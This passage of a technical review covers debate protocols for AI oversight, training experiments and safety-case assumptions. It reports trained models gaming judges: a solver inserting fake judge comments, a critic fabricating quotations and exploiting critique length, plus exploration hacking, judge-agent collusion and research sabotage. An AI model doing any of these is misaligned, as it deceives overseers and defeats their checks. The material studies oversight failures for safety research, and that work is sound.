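Alice first carries out the computation and prepares one long message with her answer to every question and the value of every intermediate step. She encodes it with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different messages differ in a large share of their positions, so the verifier can detect a bad one by reading only a few. The verifier then saves her state and, instead of receiving the whole message, asks for one position at a time, restoring the saved state before each request. Alice can't remember the other requests or adapt her replies to them, so the effect is the same as if she had published the whole message at the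 start. Cross-examination in the human trials relied on the same idea.

In one run, Alice could get away with a lie in three ways. She might encode a record that doesn't lead to the output she claims, misreport the positions that the verifier asks for, or give false answers that the verifier doesn't sample. The proof bounds her chances of succeeding in these ways by 1/12, 1/12 and 1/6, which add up to 1/3. The last bound requires $\lceil (\ln 6)/\varepsilon \rceil$ sampled judgments, or six for $\varepsilon = 0.31$. Independent repetitions can make the total risk as small as needed.

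The guarantee doesn't require anyone to be honest, and it holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power. It fails if she can write notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, so the verifier must control everything her machine can reach. The protocol also doesn't count the work of saving and restoring her state, although restoring a real model means copying its state each time.

### The test on handwritten digits

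Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task based on the 2018 experiment with MNIST digits. The black box was again an image classifier that takes six pixels as input. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and returned whether a majority of its answers favoured a given digit. The number of sets ranged from $2^8$ to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million).

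The verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, and this number hardly changed with the size of the computation. The theory predicts as much. The median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32, and the researchers wanted a chance of at most $2^{-41}$ that all the samples would miss. With $\varepsilon = 0.31$, that takes 77 samples:

$$0.69^{77} \approx 4\times10^{-13} < 2^{-41}.$$

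At the largest size, the verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, while direct evaluation took 16. Below about seven million sets, direct evaluation was faster. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These times come from looking up stored classifier answers in a table. If each answer required a person or a large model, the number of queries would matter far more.

This experiment shows that the protocol uses the predicted amount of resources, but it is a poor test of whether the protocol is needed. Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority, the verifier could estimate the result without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to determine later questions, and these computations did neither. The researchers also picked 50 images for which the smallest computation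 was robust enough, and the reported runs used honest provers.

### Verifiers that learn

The protocols so far specify exactly what the verifier does, but another line of work trains the verifier along with the prover. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews its history. In 2021, Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which a strong model learns to give answers that a weaker model can check. They studied when the equilibria of such games correspond to valid proof systems, as did Hammond and Adam-Day in their 2025 work on neural interactive proofs. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues found that this kind of training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

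A result about equilibria applies only if training reaches one, and whether it does is also an open problem for prover-estimator debate. A learned verifier may be accurate on average and still have weaknesses that a prover can find. Zhang and colleagues mention that language models acting as judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the models wrote those answers themselves. A model can therefore serve as the checker in their protocol only if someone can bound, for every possible prover, the chance that it accepts a false claim.

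### Two bounds for a human verifier

Zhang and colleagues consider a person who questions a language model about one fixed claim. The claim is true or false regardless of what the person thinks, and the person may make mistakes when checking it. In doubly-efficient debate and the proofs for robust computations, by contrast, human judgments define what is correct.

The review has a fixed number of rounds. In each one, the person chooses a check and the model supplies the details needed for it. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim. Clarifying questions may guide later checks but don't count as evidence.

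The guarantee depends on two limits in each round, one on how often the check would pass a false claim if the person carried it out correctly, and one on how often the person carries it out wrongly. From these, Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model does and even if the rounds depend on one another. If the model is honest, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and that the person checks correctly.

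One example is checking whether a matrix product $AB = C$ is correct. The person picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If the product is wrong, these two vectors agree at most half the time. For 20-by-20 matrices, this takes about 400 multiplications instead of 8,000. Suppose the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks and the model always answers adequately. A wrong product then passes each check with probability at most $0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52$, and a correct one passes with probability at least 0.98.

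| Checks that must pass | Chance of accepting a wrong product, at most | Chance of accepting a correct product, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

If the targets are 5% and 90%, only a review of exactly five checks meets both. The 2% is assumed for this calculation. Zhang and colleagues also give a matrix example in which five checks succeed and direct multiplication with the same effort fails, but they too assume how demanding each task is for a person.

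Their other main example is less favourable. A conference organiser checks a schedule with $J$ requirements by picking one at random, which exposes any conflict with probability at least $1/J$. With 20 requirements and no human errors, the organiser needs 59 such checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, about three times as many as checking every requirement once. Random checks save effort only if an error must leave traces in many places, as with the matrix product or a robust computation. A single conflict in a schedule is as hard to find by sampling as a single flaw in an obfuscated argument.

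It is also unclear how to measure the second number. Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure only with language models as both prover and verifier, on two sets of difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models but not others, answers that the verifier accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend. These tests don't measure how often people err. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they differed widely on individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

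## What happens when language models are trained this way

The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training can find one. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models under the protocol and concludes that it "consistently fails to elicit truthful or robust reasoning". The paper's measurements support a narrower conclusion, because neither model learned much and the experiment therefore never reached the situation the theorems describe.

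### The direct test

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* had proposed fine-tuning a pre-trained language model through debate. Guan and Hou did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. Alice and Bob started as copies of it and then trained separately. The questions came from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, whose passages often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that one of the listed answers was correct. That answer could be chosen by another model or at random, so Alice might have to defend an answer she hadn't chosen.

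The debates then followed the protocol's usual rounds of splitting and estimating, but a larger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash) replaced the human judge. This judge model checked the last claim several times and used the majority answer.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates about each claim in a batch. Bob's weights changed in every iteration and Alice's in every fifth, so Alice received at most 20 updates. This schedule is in line with the advice from Brown-Cohen and colleagues to update Bob more often.

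Bob trained to minimise his Brier score, which is the squared difference between his probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and an estimator who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. For comparison, Guan and Hou ran debates on 300 held-out questions without updating either model, and Bob's score varied widely. A few of his replies gave no valid probability and received a score of zero, the same as a perfect prediction.

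With training, his scores had fewer of the highest spikes but stayed noisy and did not steadily improve. His accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 0.6. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, stayed almost flat, so she was playing much as she had before training.

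Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Bob's scores still fluctuated, and Alice's average reward stayed near zero. The larger version took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the smaller version, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. Bob answered close to 0.5 at every level, even though he could see the whole passage.

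Guan and Hou describe a test of final answers on held-out questions but don't report the accuracy. They also describe two trained baselines, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary debate in which a challenger picks the next subclaim, but they compare the trained pair only with the untrained pair. So the paper doesn't show whether the training made answers better or worse, or whether another form of debate would have done better with the same models.

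### Different rewards from the protocol's

Bob's Brier score isn't the reward that the protocol prescribes. Suppose that 60% of some group of subclaims are true and Bob gives each of them the probability $p$. His average Brier score is

$$0.6\,(1-p)^2 + 0.4\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$, whatever Alice does. Under the protocol, if Alice always says "too low", Bob's average loss on the judge's ruling is $0.6 - p$, and his best reply is to say 1. She can then switch to "too high" and gain 0.4. Bob has a reason to settle on 0.6 only if Alice keeps responding to his errors.

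The Brier score should therefore be easier to learn from. It gives Bob a fixed target, and he can't gain by denying a correct answer. But the theorems are about a different game, in which Bob is penalized for contradicting his own earlier estimates.

It also requires labels for the subclaims, which the protocol was designed to do without. Guan and Hou write that the ruling on the last claim "induces correctness labels for the path of subclaims" above it, but don't explain how. A ruling on one subclaim generally can't settle the claim above it. In the RSA-2048 example, nine of the ten ranges contain no factor, yet the claim that the number is prime is still false. If the labels were simply passed upwards, many would have been wrong.

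Alice's reward differed too. Guan and Hou say it encouraged her to find subclaims Bob had misjudged and to reach correct final answers, but they give no formula. They don't mention her stating the direction of Bob's error, the initial reward, or stakes that rise each round. In the original protocol, Alice can say "about right" every time and never end up below zero. Here her average reward was mostly negative, so she either had no such option or never learned to use it.

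### What the failure says about the theory

The theorems assume that the decompositions are valid, that Alice can answer her own subclaims, and that Bob plays close to his best reply. The models met none of these conditions, so their failure doesn't contradict the theorems. Guan and Hou also say that it doesn't refute the framework.

They also call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The limitations they list include small models, shallow debates, noisy rulings and the lack of any supervision of how Alice split her claims. Any of these could explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The abstract says that the agents ended up exploiting Bob's weaknesses or collapsing into uninformative equilibria. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Alice had barely changed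 after 20 updates and so hadn't converged on anything.

The noise also limits what we can learn from Bob's scores. If 60% of the subclaims were true, an estimator who knew only that would score 0.24 instead of 0.25. Bob's scores swing too widely from one iteration to the next to show an improvement this small.

The experiment does show that a lot has to work before the incentives matter. Even with labels, which a real application wouldn't have, small models didn't learn to give reliable probabilities for free-form claims about a long text. When the subclaims are unrelated to the claim, rewarding good estimates of them can't help. Guan and Hou recommend building up in stages: first find leaf claims that a program can check, then collect coherent decompositions, then train Bob alone until he is calibrated, and only then train both players. They would test hidden flaws last. Their experiment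 included no obfuscated arguments, so it didn't test the protocol on the problem it was invented to solve.

### Simpler debates against a judge that can be fooled

The more encouraging results of 2026 come from a much simpler game, in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a judge rules on the whole exchange. The game has no subclaims to choose between and no probabilities. The researchers tested whether a critic could stop the first model from learning to fool the judge.

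Such reward hacking is a serious problem when the judge is a language model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school-level maths problems using a model's verdicts as the reward. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a panel of three judges that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that judges given no examples are easy to exploit on such problems.

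In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added a critic to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgment supplies the reward. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge alone could solve about two thirds of them. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

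The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. They compared debate with two alternatives: the same training without Bob, and training that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers, which served as an approximate upper limit.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
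|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues consider its stability more important than the two extra points. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. Without him, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. On a task without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

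The transcripts show that, without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. Such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice still took shortcuts but no longer posed as the judge.

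Some of the delay in hacking may reflect slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for the baseline, to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each debate batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs don't test this explanation because they differed only in their random seeds. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain debate's higher peak, though. The researchers acknowledge that their 99.87% probability that debate has the better peak is too high, because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

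They also checked whether the players were still changing by pairing versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training. Later versions of Alice did better against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob improved until about 25%. Neither showed clear improvement after those points, and the researchers saw no cycles in which each side kept undoing the other's progress. This is consistent with being near a local equilibrium, though not necessarily a global one. Alice and Bob shared one set of weights and trained at the same time, so Bob received no extra updates.

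### A critic who learns to fool the judge

Bob can exploit the judge as well. In early runs with no limit on length, his critiques grew until he won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. They prevented it by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, but this left Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

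One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded anything and behaved in the same way as a Bob whose prompt asked for the strongest case against Alice. Bob was rewarded only when the judge rejected Alice's solution, and this reward affected his behavior more than the prompt did.

The same effect worked in the other direction when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes said that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy nearly matched that of an Alice with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a harmful tendency learned in training might be harder to remove than one from a prompt.

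To see how the judge's ability matters, the researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. Bob then made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply to the critique, her accuracy rose to nearly what it had been with the stronger judge and only a critique. With the stronger judge, allowing her to reply had brought no benefit.

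A further experiment tested separately whether Bob could recognize a correct solution and whether he could convince the judge. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. Bob became reasonably good at saying whether Alice's solution was right, but he improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

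The judge here had to rule on the final answer to a whole problem, which it wouldn't have to do in recursive debate. Even if Bob found a faulty step, the answer might still be right, so the judge had to solve the problem independently.

Learning to fool a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, performance on held-out problems dropped much more with direct training on correct answers than with training with the judge. They suggest that a judge's weak spots are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on many others.

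### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that used a similar game and in which reward hacking got worse. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or the same model as the debaters. The researchers compared two kinds of debate, one with a single critique and one with a rebuttal and a final word for Bob, to two baselines, training without a critic and training on correct answers.

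With the small judge, both kinds of debate produced more correct solutions than training without a critic, but fewer than training on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. The comparison used a single random seed, and the researchers put more effort into the prompts for debate than for the baseline. They present the result as an illustration and make no claim about which method is better. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems, which they believe is why the researchers who ran the comparison limited each turn to 768 tokens (roughly, pieces of words).

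In the longer debates, the small judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes Bob called a solution correct in the first critique, then attacked it in the last turn, when Alice could no longer respond.

Alice's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. An inaccurate judge can still give useful rewards, because training compares Alice's solutions to the same question with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but the average reward is still 0.08 higher for a correct solution than for a wrong one, which pushes Alice towards correct answers. A developer who wants only good solutions might accept such a judge, but someone who wants to rely on its verdicts, or on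 Bob's honesty, could not.

Kenton and colleagues' length limits restrain Bob but don't give anyone a reason to check whether he is telling the truth. Another approach is to reward a model for criticising the critic. In a method of this kind by Shao and others (2025), one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique. Li and colleagues say this method has been important in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning.

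### When a critic helps a judge without any training

Before a training run, a developer can check whether a critic improves the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did this for five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Alice proposed a solution, and Bob could agree or disagree with it. In the baseline, called consultancy, Alice argued for her solution without a critic.

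The judge's score is macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and on incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. The table also shows how often the judge checked the solution when it reached a correct verdict, rather than summarising what the debaters had said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checks, without and with a critic |
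|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where Bob helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training, because each wrong solution the judge accepts teaches Alice to produce more like it.

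Elasky and colleagues attribute the pattern to two conditions. Bob has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat his critique as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain, so we can't tell from these data how much each one matters. The researchers also say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the conditions are easy to measure in advance, and they fit what Kenton and colleagues saw when a weakened judge accepted Bob's bluffs without checking them.

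Nearly all of the benefit came from Bob's opening statement. In the pairs where he helped, leaving out the later replies changed the verdict in at most 6% of cases. Kenton and colleagues did find a benefit from a rebuttal, but Bob had not yet been trained to mislead anyone in these experiments, and a reply to a critic helps more once the critic has learned to invent errors.

Elasky and colleagues say the problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their set-up, because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. In fact, the theory concerns debates with many levels. Their game could also produce a simple version of the problem if neither debater could find the bug in Alice's program. Bob could then say only that he distrusts the program, and a judge who rightly insists on checking his claims would have nothing to check. The benchmark problems weren't chosen to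 create such cases.

### Rewards in each round and rewards at the end

Prover-estimator debate has a reward in every round, whereas in the simpler games everything depends on a verdict at the end.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that also gave each turn its own reward, though of a different kind. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers to QuALITY questions. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the quotations that the debaters chose from the story. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate, which the researchers estimated by playing the debate out. Training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Because the debaters had to defend whichever answer they were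 given, the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues also found a way to assign credit for the final verdict to individual turns. They played a debate up to a randomly chosen turn, sampled several replies for that turn, and played each version to the end. Since everything before that turn was the same, differences in the final votes came from the reply and the chance events that followed it.

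The theorems about prover-estimator debate limit only Alice's total reward, so a developer could add up the rewards and give them all at the end without losing the guarantees. But the guarantees do require some of the rewards to depend on whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other, and none of these experiments included such rewards.

Rewarding Alice after each round might also help training less than expected. The stakes rise each round, so she can gain or lose the most on the judge's ruling. Her first choices affect that ruling, so noise in the ruling obscures their effect no matter when the rewards arrive. Sampling several continuations from the same point, as Kenton and colleagues did, would reduce this problem but require several complete debates for each move.

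| Study | When the reward came | Recursive arguments | Obfuscated arguments tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Hou | Bob: for each labelled subclaim; Alice: a total for the whole debate | Yes, but shallow | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | At the end, from the judge's votes | No | No |
| Concurrent experiment on MATH | At the end, from the judge's verdict | No | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | No training; one verdict at the end | No | No |
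| Arnesen and colleagues | For each speech, based on the expected final verdict | No | No |

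## What the guarantees assume about the judge and the training

The theorems on recursive debate treat human judgment as the standard of truth. Li and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues both model the judge as an oracle, and a claim at the lowest level counts as true if the oracle's answer is yes. An honest Alice therefore always wins in FBS debate partly because the final ruling agrees with her by definition. If people would misjudge such a claim, the theorems treat their mistake as the right answer. (Zhang and colleagues avoid this by including a separate limit on how often a person carries out a check wrongly.)

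How reliable human judgment has to be depends on the protocol.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Suppose the judge rules wrongly on a share $e$ of the final claims, at random. The following calculation is not in either paper. In FBS debate, an honest Alice now loses a run with probability $e$. If her answer is wrong, Bob's draws may lead to a false claim with a probability of only $\rho^{-d}$. She loses if they do and the judge rules correctly, or if they don't and the judge makes a mistake:

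$$\mathbb{P}[\text{Alice loses with a wrong answer}] \ge \rho^{-d}(1-e) + (1-\rho^{-d})\,e = e + (1-2e)\,\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, $\rho^{-d}$ is 1/64, or 1.6%. If $e$ is also 1.6%, Alice may lose only about twice as often with a wrong answer as with a right one. So $e$ must be well below 1.6% for a single loss to be good evidence against an answer. The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed to tell a wrong answer from a right one with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

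| Judge's error rate | Alice loses with a right answer | Alice loses with a wrong answer, at least | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6% | 191 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 290 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.5% | 770 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.4% | 2,900 |
| 10% | 10% | 11.3% | 6,600 |

These figures assume that a developer tolerates some losses and compares their number with how many the judge's errors alone would produce. This requires knowing the judge's error rate $e$ accurately. A developer who believes it is 5% when it is really 6.4% would mistake right answers for wrong ones. The simpler rule, which rejects an answer after one loss in 191 runs, needs a much more accurate judge. With an error rate of 1%, a right answer passes all 191 runs only 15% of the time. For the rule to accept 95% of right answers, the judge could make at most one mistake in about 3,700 rulings.

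Prover-estimator debate is also sensitive to mistakes, because the judge's ruling carries the highest stakes and the initial reward for a correct answer carries the lowest. Random errors by the judge can lower an honest Alice's average gain from the ruling by $e$, so her guaranteed payoff falls from $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ to $\rho^{-(d+1)} - e$. In the same example, the guarantee is 1/256, so it disappears once the judge errs on more than 0.4% of final claims. Alice can avoid some of this loss by saying "about right" when Bob's estimate is close.

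### Random and predictable errors

Random errors slow training but don't change what it rewards. Even when the judge errs 10% of the time, Alice loses at least 1.25 percentage points more often with a wrong answer than with a right one, compared with 1.6 points for a perfect judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore treats random errors as something that should average out during training. A developer can also reduce them by having more people judge each question. If 13 people each err independently on 10% of questions, their majority is wrong on about 1 question in 10,000.

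None of this helps when people make the same mistake. If everyone finds the same flawed statistical argument convincing, a panel of 13 will accept it, and repeating the debate will give the same result. Alice can also learn which mistakes people make. In FBS debate, she could make sure that every false claim supporting a wrong answer is one the judge accepts. Bob might then draw a false claim every time and still never win.

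In prover-estimator debate, Bob's losses depend on the judge's rulings, so training teaches him to predict those rulings, including any predictable mistakes. He would give a high probability to a falsehood that people reliably believe, so Alice could receive the full reward for a wrong answer. Her average reward, which a developer would use to check whether training had worked, would look normal.

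Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that optimisation concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An error rate measured on ordinary questions may therefore greatly understate how often the judge errs on the questions that trained debaters put to it.

Earlier trials with people may also have made human oversight look better than it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to succeed. The human evaluators knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the positive results. This advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

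### Allowing Bob to overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests changing the debate so that Alice can't rely on a small set of bad judgments. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, but that nobody knows which ones.

Bob then chooses a classifier that marks at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in $\mu$ as unreliable. Whenever the debate needs a ruling on a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

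Suppose people tend to trust large surveys even when the sample is badly skewed. Bob could mark every question about whether a large survey is representative. Alice would then lose if her argument depended on the answers to those questions, but she could still win if experiments also supported her conclusion. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument robust to an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors. He is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited, because they could then consider only sets of errors with an efficient description.

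The classifier would usually be too large for Bob to write down. Irving proposed saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him whether to reject each question. The developers would reset Cliff after every answer, as in the rewinding protocol, and test him on questions from $\mu$ to make sure he didn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't see how to construct him gradually during a debate, because different branches of an argument can raise the same question.

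A harder problem is choosing $\mu$. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, while trained debaters steer every debate into that 1%. The judge would then nearly always be wrong, even though the assumption about ordinary questions was true. Developers can instead choose $\mu$ to match the questions that come up in debates, which they can observe by running the trained models. But they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

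In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check $\varepsilon$ when the right answers are unknown. He also worried that Bob could reject every judgment relevant to a particular debate, since these cover a tiny fraction of all possible questions. In the earlier example, Bob could overrule the judge on all 66 papers that support Alice's claim and stay far below a 1% limit. An honest Alice would then lose despite having a robust argument.

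Irving replied to the first point that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison, provided that $\mu$ is known. Otherwise, developers might raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. He acknowledged that this chooses $\varepsilon$ for competitiveness rather than safety.

### From a good debate to an honest agent

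Even a perfect judge would not be enough to make a trained system safe to use. Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch sets out what else a developer would have to show. Their example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and returns a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

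The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
3. This fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
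4. An agent with this error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The debate protocols mostly address the second claim. To explain it, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an enormous computation that writes out the whole tree of arguments and has a simulated human judge decide every path. The results on obfuscated arguments and stability are about how closely debate matches this computation, but they don't show that the computation would give true answers.

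That depends on both the human judgments and the form of the argument. A debater might change the meaning of a word between subclaims, as in the trial debate about the iceberg. A judge who sees only the final claim wouldn't notice, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose it. Some truths may also have no good step-by-step argument. An experienced researcher may recognise that a project is promising without being able to derive this from simpler claims.

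Buhl and colleagues also wrote that prover-estimator debate would return no answer when an argument is unstable. But under the published rules, Alice always gives an answer, though she may earn less for it. A developer who wanted the system to abstain would have to add a way to recognise unstable arguments.

### The simulated judge

In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges makes the rulings. The developer therefore has to show both that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model imitates people closely enough. To check the first, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare rulings with known answers. Good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers. As for imitation, they worry that a capable judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the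 agent.

A weaker judge model may be less able to deceive anyone, but it may also respond to arguments differently than people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges began with either correct or mistaken general beliefs. People corrected their judgments through debate, but the weaker AI models did not. Evidence that debate helps human judges is therefore not enough to justify replacing them with a weaker model.

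### Strategies the models never try

Exploration hacking is again a problem for the first claim. For instance, Bob might never try an effective counterargument because he doesn't want people to know about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating what he might have missed by sampling many attempts from a trusted model and looking at the best ones, or by training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They present these as early ideas.

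The protocols don't rule out exploration hacking either, since their theorems describe what happens when the players already use good strategies. FBS debate partly reduces the problem when an ordinary program plays Bob, because the program won't deliberately hold back. Alice could still avoid certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them.

Exploration is also less useful when the reward is less accurate. If the judge has predictable weaknesses, Alice will find them by searching thoroughly for high rewards. A developer therefore needs good human input before better exploration will help.

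### Training that continues in use

An agent might give honest answers in training and behave differently afterwards. To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debates on every answer and action while the agent is in use, and retraining it every $k$ steps with the same debate-based rewards. The theorems about debate don't cover how fast an agent changes between updates.

This approach works only if single mistakes are cheap. Let $c$ be the most that one decision can cost and $\varepsilon$ the fraction of wrong decisions that training fails to remove. Over $T$ decisions, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on the total loss, compared with an aligned system, of order

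$$c\,k\sqrt{T} + c\,\varepsilon\,T.$$

The first term covers the mistakes that occur before retraining can correct them, and its average per decision shrinks over time. The second term continues to add as much as $c\varepsilon$ per decision. With $k=10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, ignoring constant factors. After that, most of the bound comes from errors that the debates never correct.

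For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as possible, and argue that successful sabotage would still take many bad actions. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%. If the errors occur independently, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about 0.3%. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes only harmful actions in the next has the same average error rate. Frequent retraining is meant to interrupt such a run, but it works only if the debates detect the bad actions.

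FBS debate gives a guarantee for each question, so developers could use it to debate a single risky action repeatedly before allowing it. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar check on the finished paper, where developers would use the paper only if it passed several debates in a row. Repeating the debate doesn't protect against a mistake that the judge makes every time.

If a single action could cause a disaster, the third and fourth claims fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates on candidate actions before the agent takes any, but they are far from confident that this would be enough. They didn't consider their overall argument strong with the techniques available in 2025. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), three of them and Bowkis warn that debate may not work for tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because existing protocols have no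 good way to combine correlated evidence.

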